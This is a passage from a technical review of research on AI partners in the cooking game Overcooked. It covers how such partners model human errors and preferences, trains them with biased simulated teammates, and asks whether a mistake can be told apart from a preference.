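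The reference distribution treats each situation separately, so a player who ignores what is in the left pot is no more likely than anyone else to ignore what is in the right one. Any link between the two errors has to come from the reward or from the network's tendency to handle similar states alike. Laidlaw and Dragan expect people to act similarly in similar states, so it is a little odd that the reference distribution doesn't reflect this.

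### Two ways of updating

Once the game starts, the AI has to work out which values of $z$ fit the person. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods.

The first, mean-field variational inference, keeps an estimate of each of the 1,000 numbers, with a mean and a spread. After each timestep, the AI adjusts these to make the person's actions more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting distribution. This is slow, and a single mean and spread can't represent uncertainty between two distinct habits, such as always going clockwise and always going counterclockwise. The estimate can only fall somewhere between them, which may not match how anyone plays.

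The second method skips the estimate of $z$. The researchers sampled 50,000 policies and played one game with each. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on the results to predict a player's next action from the current state and everything the player had done before. Because the simulated players had steady habits, the transformer learns to detect a player's habits and predict that they will continue. It does this with a real person without any further training.

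In each simulated game, both chefs shared the same $z$ and therefore the same habits. A real pair may well not.

### Predicting real players

Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well the models predicted a player's next action at each timestep, using human games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Neither Boltzmann rationality nor a self-play agent did better than random guessing on any of the three layouts. The policy distribution came close to a behaviour clone trained on separate human recordings when it used the transformer, but did worse with the slower variational method.

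In each layout, the researchers also picked out a situation that came up several times in one game, where the player made the same poor choice each time. The policy distribution's predictions shifted towards the player's repeated choice, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting the wrong action. These cases are hand-picked, but they show that the pattern in the route example also occurs with real people.

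A model can score well in the headline comparison just by predicting that people wait, as with Yang and colleagues' plain clone. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the timesteps in which players stood still, Boltzmann rationality did better, although the clone and the policy distribution still beat it. Its "no better than chance" result therefore partly reflects how badly it predicts waiting. The policy distribution was also slightly less accurate than the clone on the remaining actions, which are the ones that move onions.

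The researchers tested whether the AI could learn from observation alone, without the reward, by starting from purely random policies and updating on each player's actions. At first, its predictions rivalled the clone's, but the model had mostly learned that people wait. When waiting was excluded, its predictions were poor. Training a new network on the player's moves during the game also worked less well than the policy distribution. Three minutes of play is apparently too little to learn a player's behavior from scratch, but it may be enough to learn how she differs from a decent player.

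That advantage depends on knowing the rules and the reward. The method also used some human data, since the researchers compared some settings, including $\alpha$ and the length of $z$, by how well they predicted people. It still relied on recordings much less than cloning does.

### Does better prediction make a better partner?

Laidlaw and Dragan trained some AI partners with players sampled from the policy distribution and others with a Boltzmann-rational player. They then paired each partner with a human proxy rather than a live person.

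On all three layouts, partners trained on the policy distribution did better than those trained on Boltzmann rationality. They scored close to the human-aware agent, which had trained with a clone, but did not always match it, particularly on Forced Coordination. This is a good result for a method that needs no recordings to train on, but training with a varied set of partners could also produce it, without the AI learning anything about the person during the game.

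The more telling test compared trained partners that could use the other player's earlier actions with ones that could see only the current state. If inferring habits during play helps, the partners with memory should score higher, but both kinds scored about the same.

Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that the problem lies in training. Their first attempts at a partner with memory performed poorly, and they got stable results only by giving it the internal state of a network that had already learned to predict players. The test may also be part of the problem. The proxy is a single model trained to imitate many people, so it has few steady habits, such as always going counterclockwise, for an AI to detect. A fairer test would use a different person, or at least a model of a different person, in each game.

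A third possibility is that knowing about a partner is useful only if the AI can act on that knowledge. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with memory alongside partners who were quick at some jobs and slow at others. The training did not explicitly require the agents to model their partners, but in the main condition each agent had an extra action that assigned its partner to either prepare ingredients or serve soup.

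With new partners, these agents outscored both agents without memory and agents that had trained with only one partner. They also tended to assign partners the job they did faster. To see what the agents remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict a partner's speed from the agent's memory. Speed became easier to predict as a game went on, and was clearly harder to predict for agents that had played with the same range of partners but couldn't assign them jobs.

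An AI chef in the standard game can't assign jobs, so this fits the 2022 result. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because the partners in these experiments differed in speed, not in the mistakes they made. A chef that knows its partner always goes counterclockwise can also benefit without giving orders, by walking the same way.

### Errors that depend on the situation

A person may be perfectly reliable at the serving counter and hopeless at a crowded pot. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality has one $\beta$ for both. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed letting it vary with the state:

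$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_{s \in \tau} \beta(s)\, c(s)\right)$$

Here $c(s)$ is the cost of passing through state $s$, the negative of the reward. Where $\beta(s)$ is low, costs hardly affect what the person does.

This can explain a repeated detour, which a single $\beta$ can't. Say the short way takes 1 unit of time and the long way takes 2. If $\beta(s)$ is 1 on the short way but only 0.25 on the long way, the person doesn't notice how much time the long way takes. She acts as though it took 0.5 units, so the model gives her a 0.62 probability of choosing it.

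But the formula only uses $\beta(s)$ multiplied by the cost, so a chef who fails to notice the cost of the long way looks the same as one who minds it less. Lerner addresses this by learning from several people at once, assuming they share a goal and differ only in where they go wrong. The method then treats what they have in common as the reward and the rest as error. With a single player, it has no basis for separating the two.

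Lerner fits $\beta(s)$ to a set of each person's recorded runs, so the method doesn't learn during a game. It also treats those runs as independent, an assumption that fails if people get better as they play. The planned experiments on Overcooked recordings from 88 people were never run. The only result is from a small grid, where the method recovered settings from behaviour that the model itself had generated. There is almost no evidence yet on whether the method describes people's errors accurately.

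### Newer ways of learning about a partner

Some recent work has moved towards networks that learn a partner's habits from observed play. *CooT* (2025) trains transformers to coordinate "in context", meaning that they adapt to a partner without changing their weights. Laidlaw and Dragan's transformer extends a habit in a similar way, but *CooT* aims to act well with the partner, not just predict her.

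Outside Overcooked, *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes people by how many steps of reasoning they apply to their partner. A level-1 player plans against a simple level-0 partner, a level-2 player plans against a level-1 partner, and so on. In simulation, a human and a robot at different levels still stabilised a shared system, but by different paths. Someone who keeps getting in the AI's way may be reasoning at a low level rather than favouring that route.

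In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) start from another explanation for repeated behaviour, that the partner can't do what she keeps avoiding. Their AI represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as being able to pick up onions or deliver dishes. After each task, it samples many possible lists, works out the plan the pair would have followed under each one, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. It concludes that the partner has an ability if enough of the remaining lists include it. It then uses these estimated abilities to plan the next task, and can reuse them in a new kitchen or with a new recipe.

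The AI updates its estimate of the partner's abilities only after a task ends, so it can't correct itself halfway through a dish. The method also assumes that the partner plans optimally within her limits. In a simulated household with a clear best plan for each chore, the estimates were nearly perfect within five tasks. In an Overcooked-style kitchen with ten abilities, the error after five tasks was between 0.18 and 0.2, which suggests that the AI was wrong about roughly two of the ten. Many plans in that kitchen earn about the same score, so a partner who chooses a different plan from the AI's can look unable to carry out the AI's plan.

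This problem was worse with real people, whose play often differed substantially from the planner's in the 225 games Tisnikar and colleagues collected from 15 participants. An AI that compares a person with a single ideal plan may reject the correct list of abilities because the person did things in a different order. The researchers instead generate varied plans for each list and keep the list if any plan comes close to what the person did. This substantially improved the estimates, but the researchers tested it on recorded games, so no participant played with an AI that was using the estimates.

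## Can a partner prepare for biased people without human data?

An AI chef can practise with odd partners without human data, because designers can simulate them, but the designers must choose which oddities to include. The first successful method used partners of varying skill who all tried to score points. Yu and colleagues added partners with other preferences, such as for tomatoes. Their agent did far better than its rivals when paired with a scripted player that only cooks tomatoes. With real people, it clearly scored higher in two of five kitchens, neither of which was the tomato kitchen.

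### Fictitious co-play

The simpler method is fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play, each from different random starting weights. Because the agents never trained together, they could settle on different conventions. The researchers saved three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the agent when it reached half its final reward, and the fully trained agent. This produced a pool of 96 partners, and the weaker versions required no extra training because every agent passes through those stages.

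A new agent then practises with partners drawn at random from the pool and learns to score as high as it can with all of them. The partners no longer learn, so only the new agent adapts. Its network keeps a memory of the game so far, which lets it treat a beginner differently from an expert.

Training with the weaker versions as well as the finished experts greatly improved the agent's results. With a human proxy as its partner, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game across five layouts, compared with 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues trained the agent with finished experts only. With an untrained partner, training only with experts lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0. An agent that has worked only with experts has had little practice at doing its partner's share. Varying the design of the partners' networks as well brought no further gain.

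In a study with 114 people recruited online, the fictitious co-play agent scored significantly higher than agents that had trained in self-play, in a population or with a behaviour clone, and participants preferred it to all of them. This supports the possibility, raised by Carroll and colleagues in 2019, that enough variety in training could replace much of the human data. But the clone was a fairly weak baseline, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout, less than half as many as Carroll and colleagues, and split them between the training clone and the proxy. In Liang and colleagues' later comparison, each approach did better on one layout.

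Fictitious co-play exposes an agent to mistakes, including repeated ones, because its training partners include half-trained networks. But people may not make the same mistakes.

### A pool full of onion cooks

Every agent in a fictitious co-play pool learns from the game's score, so none of them pursues any other goal. Yu and colleagues show why this matters with their Distant Tomato kitchen, where onion and tomato soup each earn 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in 10 timesteps instead of 20, but the extra walking it requires makes onion soup the better choice.

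When the researchers ran fictitious co-play in this kitchen, every partner in the pool ended up cooking only onion soup. The final agent therefore learned to handle only onions. If a person put a tomato in an empty pot, the agent would add an onion, which made the soup worthless.

The weaker versions in the pool don't solve this problem, because they are still learning to cook onions. More random starting points might not help either, since each new agent would learn from the same score. The pool needs some partners that are rewarded for going to the tomatoes.

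### Hidden-utility self-play, step by step

Yu and colleagues gave partners such reasons by inventing rewards for them. They call the method hidden-utility self-play, or HSP.

It begins with a list of game events, such as taking an onion or delivering a soup. Each simulated partner gets a random weight for every event, and its hidden reward at a timestep is the sum of the weights of the events that have just happened:

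$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \phi(s, a_1, a_2)^{T} w$$

Here $\phi$ records which events occurred and $w$ lists the weights. The table gives some of the weights the researchers allowed in Distant Tomato, and those of a made-up partner who likes tomatoes and dislikes onions.

| Event | Possible weights | Example partner |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −5, 0, 5 | −5 |
| Taking a tomato from the dispenser | 0, 10, 20 | 10 |
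| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | −10 |
| Putting a tomato in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | 10 |
| Making a pot's contents worthless | 0, 10 | 0 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 | 0 |
| Each point earned from an order | 0, 1 | 1 |

Suppose the example partner has a weight of zero for the four events that the table leaves out. If it makes a tomato soup alone, it gets 20 points for each of three tomatoes and another 20 for the order, a total of 80. If it makes an onion soup alone, it loses 15 points for each of three onions and gets 20 for the order, a total of −25. The difference between these totals now makes the long walk worthwhile.

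Some possible partners are much stranger. Half of all weight combinations leave out the game's score, and half give the partner 10 points for ruining a soup.

Next, each biased partner trains together with an ordinary agent. The biased partner tries to maximise its hidden reward, while the ordinary agent tries to maximise the game's score. If $\pi_w$ is the biased partner's policy, $\pi_a$ the ordinary agent's and $R_t$ the game's reward, training aims for a pair in which neither player could do better by changing its policy alone:

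$$J(\pi_a, \pi_w \mid R_w) \ge J(\pi_a, \pi_w' \mid R_w), \qquad J(\pi_a, \pi_w \mid R_t) \ge J(\pi_a', \pi_w \mid R_t)$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, which training only approximates in practice. When its partner is a tomato lover, the ordinary agent can earn more by helping with tomato soup than by spoiling it. The tomato lover therefore learns to play alongside an agent that is trying to score, and only the tomato lover, the biased partner, goes into the pool.

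Different weights often produce the same behaviour, so the researchers trained 36 biased partners and kept 18. They counted how often each event happened in a partner's games and looked for a set $S$ with large differences between its members:

$$ED(S) = \sum_{i,j \in S} \sum_k c_k \left| EC_k^{(i)} - EC_k^{(j)} \right|$$

$EC_k^{(i)}$ is the average number of times event $k$ happens with partner $i$, and $c_k$ rescales each event so that common ones don't dominate. The procedure starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the one that increases the total most. Keeping all 36 partners instead of selecting a subset lowered the final agent's average score with a human proxy from 160 to 139 in Coordination Ring and from 107 to 84 in Counter Circuit.

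The other half of the pool consists of partners trained to score points: three versions each of six agents from maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), a variant of fictitious co-play that rewards agents for behaving differently from one another. The final agent trains with all 36 partners for 100 million timesteps to maximise the real score. It has a memory and must infer what kind of player each partner is from that partner's moves.

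In Distant Tomato, the final agent also earned an extra 10 points for fetching a tomato when an unfinished pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't carrying one. It earned 5 for putting a tomato where it didn't reduce the pot's value, and lost 15 for putting one in an empty pot. These bonuses shrank during training, but only to half their original size. The researchers had therefore partly written the right response to a tomato lover into the training rewards. The rival methods seem to have used the same bonuses, but their agents would have had little chance to earn them because their pools contained no tomato lovers.

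### Clones and scripted players

HSP's hidden rewards hardly helped when it was tested with behaviour-cloned human proxies. In Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 300 and 217 from the two starting positions, compared with 292 and 204 for the best competing methods. It did about as well as MEP in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the proxies, which reproduce only a narrow range of human play and had learned to play only in onion kitchens.

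Careful engineering raised scores far more than hidden rewards did. The best published score from the first position in Asymmetric Advantages was 141, while Yu and colleagues' own version of fictitious co-play scored 283 with the same proxy. Comparing hidden rewards only with the published scores would therefore have greatly overstated their benefit.

The researchers then scripted simple players with strong preferences. One only puts tomatoes in pots, and wanders when it can't. In Distant Tomato, HSP averaged 277.9 points with this player, or about 14 soups a game. Fictitious co-play averaged 15.6, MEP 20.1 and trajectory diversity (another way of training a varied pool) 23.3, or roughly one soup a game. HSP's lead was much smaller with a script that splits its time evenly between placing tomatoes and trying to deliver soup. It averaged 234.6 with that player, and the next-best method averaged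 180.4.

Other scripted players left onions or dishes all over the counters. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored highest with both, at 107.5 and 78.5 against 88.9 and 57.2 for the next-best methods. In Coordination Ring, it did no better than MEP with the onion-scattering player.

None of the scripted players was in the training pool, and Yu and colleagues checked that the scripts produced event counts clearly different from those of the biased partners. Still, the tests suit HSP, because each script repeats one or two events, and most of those events are on the list from which HSP builds its partners. An agent could do very well on them and still do badly with someone whose bias isn't about handling objects, such as a player who always takes the long way round.

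### Sixty people in five kitchens

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each layout, and over 90% of them had never played Overcooked. They slowed the AI chefs down, because people in earlier trials disliked partners so fast that they themselves could contribute little. The participants first played freely with four agents and ranked them. They then played 24 games in which they tried to score as highly as possible. These are the average scores over the two starting positions:

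| Layout | Fictitious co-play | MEP | Trajectory diversity | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP has the lowest average in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method. Scores varied so much between games that the order of the four agents means little, but HSP shows no sign of an advantage. Onion soup is the best choice there, so participants who want a high score have a good reason to cook it, whatever their tastes, and all four agents work well with a partner who cooks onion soup.

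The agents did behave differently when a pot already held tomatoes. HSP added 1.41 suitable tomatoes per game to such pots, while the other three agents never added any. HSP also mistakenly put an onion in a tomato pot less often, 0.21 times per game against 0.37 to 0.41 for the others.

The large gains came in Counter Circuit and Many Orders. In Counter Circuit, HSP was better at passing onions across the middle counter. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, the rival agents tended to ignore the middle one. HSP collected 5.6 soups per game from it, while the others collected at most 2.0. Using the middle pot and passing onions across a counter are both good ways to score, so a person who does either isn't biased. The agent seems to have learned more about good strategies than about bad ones from the odd partners in the pool.

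The rankings from free play favour HSP more clearly. Participants preferred it to every rival in four of the five layouts, but ranked MEP higher in Coordination Ring. In Distant Tomato, they generally agreed that HSP was the best partner. Yu and colleagues treat these rankings as a more fundamental measure than scores, since someone who would rather cook tomatoes than win points may score poorly even with a partner who serves them well. However, 12 participants per layout is a small sample.

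### What random rewards leave out

Designers have to choose by hand which events the reward weights cover. In Distant Tomato, a weight on taking tomatoes can produce an agent that prefers tomatoes, but no weight applies to a route, a corner of the kitchen or a tendency to stand still. Yu and colleagues suggest learning the rewards automatically instead.

The method also needs a lot of computing, because each biased partner has to train with its own agent before the final agent can start training. Even then, the researchers tried only 36 of the about 35,000 possible weight combinations for Distant Tomato.

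The biased partners also never adapt, because they have no memory and can react only to what is in the kitchen at that moment. In theory, a hidden reward can produce any fixed policy, but people change their play during a game, as Carroll and colleagues' participants did when they learned to give way. *NestRL* (2026) presents a training regime aimed at getting both teammates to adapt to each other, and uses Overcooked kitchens where every recipe needs an ingredient from each player's side.

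Hidden rewards also make every error a preference. A partner with a hidden 10-point reward for ruining soups may play just like a person who mistakenly thinks mixed soups are valuable. The person may stop after seeing that a mixed soup earns nothing, but the partner won't. An agent that has practised only with such partners has never seen a partner correct a mistaken belief.

### Starting from known biases

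Random weights can produce simulated partners unlike any real person. In *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead built known human biases into a pool of simulated partners and trained an agent as a best response to that pool.

The group's project page, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives three examples of such biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. In a kitchen, it might make a player slow to notice that her "tomato pot" contains onions. Anchoring is relying too heavily on a first impression, such as an early guess about which pot her partner will use. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which might make her reluctant to put down an onion she carried across the room.

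A hidden reward could easily represent loss aversion by making penalties larger than bonuses. Confirmation bias and anchoring affect what a person believes, so they could produce a partner who corrects her mistake late instead of never. This makes the approach a promising complement to HSP, but the evidence is thin. In their workshop abstract, Bansal and colleagues report better results in Overcooked than with pools that lack these biases, but they give no figures and don't mention human participants.

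### Giving the agent more ways to respond

Four methods from 2026 extend this work. None gives the agent an explicit model of a partner's errors, although one produces a rough estimate of skill.

Two of the methods come from the same three researchers and focus on the agent's responses. In both, a manager network observes the game and picks a "skill", which a second network carries out for several timesteps. One skill might be filling pots while the partner delivers. The partners come from a pool that varies in ability and style of play.

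Agents of this kind often suffer from skill collapse, in which all the skills end up doing the same thing. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* tackles this with an extra reward for acting differently under different skills:

$$r_{\text{IAD}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{lo}(\cdot \mid s, z)\,\|\,\pi_{lo}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

This reward measures how far the action probabilities under skill $z$ are from their average over all skills. For example, with two equally likely skills and two possible actions, the reward is about 0.37 if the first action has a 90% probability under one skill and 10% under the other. It is zero if the probabilities are the same under both skills.

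*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* uses a different extra reward. The agent plays several games at once with different partners, and the reward is larger when a skill leads to similar situations across those games and those situations differ from the ones other skills lead to. This is meant to stop the agent from treating trivial variations in its own movements as new skills.

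The action-disentanglement agent outperformed the other agents tested when paired with unfamiliar simulated partners, a human proxy and real people. For the skill-discovery agent, the summary of results covers only simulated partners and human proxies, although the method diagram also shows an evaluation with people. In both cases, a skill is a behavior of the agent, so it may suit a partner who neglects the serving counter, but it doesn't record why she neglects it.

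### Blocking part of the game

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found a way to create biased partners without listing events. They choose a state of the game, such as a chef standing in a particular place, and penalise the simulated partners for getting close to it:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha \sum_{\tilde{s} \in \tilde{S}} \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

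Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $\tilde{S}$ is the set of penalised states, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partners still earn reward for delivering soup, so they look for ways to do it that avoid the penalised states, such as going the long way round a counter. The final agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners, without being told which states they avoid.

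The penalty works as a hidden reward and can produce the route habits missing from HSP's list of events. HSP trains a biased partner with an agent trained to score points, whereas a state-blocked partner trains with a copy of itself that avoids the same state.

Blocking something essential, such as picking up a dish, would make a partner nearly useless. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much expected reward $\Delta V$ the partners lose when a state is blocked, and choose states with probability

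$$P(\tilde{s}) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\, \Delta V(\tilde{s})\big)$$

During training, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1. At the end, a block that lowers reward by one unit comes up about 55 times as often as one that lowers it by five. With this method, independently trained copies of the agent scored 168 together in Counter Circuit. They scored 119 when the researchers chose blocked states uniformly, and 38 without any state-blocked partners.

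But the same rule makes the most damaging errors rare in training. The agent trains with many partners who take roundabout routes and few who never fetch a dish, although the second kind needs much more help.

In a study with 40 people, the state-blocking agent scored higher than six rivals on all five original layouts. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants gave it the best ratings for smooth teamwork. The researchers tuned their own method's settings for each environment but used the official versions of the rivals, which may explain some of the lead. HSP wasn't among the rivals, so the study doesn't show whether blocked states or hidden event rewards prepare an agent better.

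### New partners in new kitchens

All the methods so far train an agent for kitchens it will later play in. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains self-play agents across a huge range of computer-generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each agent, as in fictitious co-play. The final agent then practises with these partners across the same range of kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's action.

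The researchers kept the five original layouts out of training, then tested the agent with 73 people on two of them, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It scored higher than five rivals, four of which had trained on those layouts. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. Its partner pool was no more varied than an ordinary fictitious co-play pool, measured by how much the partners' action probabilities differ. A rival method with a clearly more varied pool scored lower, so variety among partners alone can't explain the result.

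Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the agent predicts its partner's movements. At each timestep, they compared the partner's current position with her position in the agent's predicted next state. The difference showed whether the agent expected her to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put. The predictions were better than chance for both simulated and human partners.

This check is useful, but it isn't a good measure of cooking errors. A chef doesn't move when she puts an ingredient in a pot, so adding the correct onion, adding a tomato that ruins the dish and pausing all count as "stay". People also wait often in Overcooked, so a model that always predicted "stay" could do much better than the 20% expected from guessing randomly among five options.

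The agent also predicted people better in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that skilled players are easier to predict, though good predictions may also help a pair score higher. If skill is the explanation, the agent's predictions are worst for the players who make the most mistakes.

Its internal state does contain some information about how good a partner is. A simple classifier could tell from that state whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. For human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely matched their reported Overcooked experience.

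The agent also acts on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion while the upper pot needs one more and the nearer, right-hand pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, it usually puts the onion in the nearer pot and relies on the partner to add the other. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself. This is sensible when the partner may not contribute, and the agent can do it without identifying the reason.

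## Can a partner tell a mistake from a preference?

An AI chef can't always tell a mistake from a preference by watching a person play. A competent player with an unusual goal can act identically to a mistaken player with the ordinary goal, and watching more of the same play won't help the AI distinguish them. It needs something else, such as an assumption about how people go wrong or a change in what the player knows. Such assumptions work well in simulation when they are roughly true. The main tests used simulated players on grids and robot tasks, not people in a kitchen.

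### Some reward fits any behaviour

Yu and colleagues justify training against partners with hidden rewards by proving that any fixed policy, however odd, is an equilibrium choice under some hidden reward (their Lemma 5.1). If the AI plays its best response for the game's score, a player with that hidden reward can't earn more of it by changing her policy. The lemma doesn't cover players who learn or adapt during the game.

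The proof works backwards from behaviour to reward. It assumes that the player gets a small bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping her choices random. How often she picks each action then determines how much more one is worth to her than another:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^*) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a^* \mid s)}$$

Here $a^*$ is her most frequent action in state $s$, and $Q$ is the total reward she can expect after taking an action. If she chooses tomatoes nine times out of ten and onions once, tomatoes must be worth $\alpha \log 9$ (about $2.2\alpha$) more to her than onions. The rest of the proof converts these differences into a reward for each step.

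Many different rewards can produce the same play. The proof allows any value for the reward of the player's favourite action in each state and adjusts the others to match. Without the bonus for randomness, even a reward of zero for everything works, because the player then has no reason to change what she does. The lemma therefore shows only that a hidden reward can reproduce any fixed habit, which is useful for building training partners. It does not show that a person with that habit has such a reward.

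Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) face the same problem with a single agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a model can always assign a well-defined reward to an agent that gives every action some probability, but this need not be the agent's own reward. Even a perfect model of the agent leaves some ambiguity because, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines reward only up to a "potential" that depends on the state. For example, if a chef gained points for picking up a tomato and lost them, adjusted for discounting, when she put it down, her best play would stay the same.

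*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that mistakes make the ambiguity much worse. It models a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Even if the AI knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly, any reward is compatible with it, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

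An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. But three of the simplest are absurd:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the tomato player |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and fetches tomatoes anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action $\pi$ takes, 0 for the rest | She wants to make exactly the moves she makes |
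| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action $\pi$ takes, 0 for the rest | She dislikes every move she makes and always picks the worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some explanations need little more than a description of the person's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter. Any sensible explanation also has an alternative that is about as simple, in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a chef who wants to deliver soup from one who tries not to and fails every time.

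These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The researchers also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of a person's biases would need many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

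Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the absurd explanations can fit her behaviour there too. Yet people routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

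### Ten trips for tomatoes

Suppose the AI has already ruled out the absurd explanations. In Yu and colleagues' Distant Tomato kitchen, onion and tomato soup earn the same, and the onions are closer. A player keeps fetching tomatoes anyway. Either she likes them, or she wrongly thinks they pay more. The AI gives each explanation a probability of 0.5, and under both it expects her to fetch a tomato on 90% of trips. After ten tomato trips, the odds of preference to false belief are

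$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.9}\right)^{10} = 1$$

The AI has learned a lot about what she does, but it still can't tell why she does it. If its designer had set the initial probability of a preference at 0.8, that probability would still be 0.8, so the AI's apparent confidence would come entirely from the designer.

Now the kitchen displays the prices. If she likes tomatoes, she should still fetch one with probability 0.9. If she only thought they paid more, the probability should drop to 0.1. She fetches another tomato, and the probability that she likes them becomes

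$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

An onion would have raised the probability of a false belief to 0.9 instead. A single trip now helps distinguish the two explanations because they predict different things.

This assumes she read the prices. If there is a 30% chance that she missed them, a mistaken player would fetch another tomato with probability $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$, and the probability of a preference rises only to 0.73. It can't exceed about 0.77 however many more tomatoes she fetches, because a mistaken player who missed the prices would also keep fetching tomatoes.

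The AI also can't infer an explanation it doesn't consider. Tisnikar and colleagues tested simulated partners with various disabilities, including one that couldn't handle vegetables and another that couldn't cut or deliver. A partner who couldn't pick up onions would keep bringing tomatoes even after seeing the prices, and an AI that didn't consider this limitation would conclude that she liked tomatoes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, similarly warns that if a model leaves out part of the situation, the reward it learns can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences.

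Yu and colleagues may have taken a mistake for a preference in their study with people. They report that participants had varied biases over onions and tomatoes, and they treat choosing tomatoes as a preference, although participants were told to score as high as possible. Tomato soup cooks in half the time in that kitchen, so someone who noticed this but underestimated the extra walking could have fetched tomatoes without liking them any better.

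### What could separate the explanations

If the AI knows what the player wants, it can treat anything she does that works against that goal as a mistake. It can't learn her goal from the score on the screen, because it is also trying to find out whether she cares about the score. Paying her for each soup would make it more plausible that she does.

Changing what a person knows can also help, as the price display did. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand could help distinguish these opposite goals. Moving the tomatoes further away would be less useful, because it would show how strongly the player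 is drawn to them but not why.

An AI chef in the standard game can't talk, but a partner that could talk could ask the human. "Which soup is worth more?" is probably a better question than "Was that a mistake?" Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

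A partner can also assume that a person has a particular bias and use that assumption to infer her preferences from her actions. If the assumption is right, the bias can even make her preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from her route which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell.

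An AI that assumes the wrong bias can mistake an error for a preference. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still finishes late. The student has underestimated the work, but an AI that assumes people overvalue immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

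### Learning the bias from behaviour

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias along with the reward. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so evidence from one task helps with the next. This assumption isn't enough by itself, because a person who always seeks reward and one who always avoids the opposite reward still look the same. So they added one of two further assumptions. Either the AI knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or it knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal.

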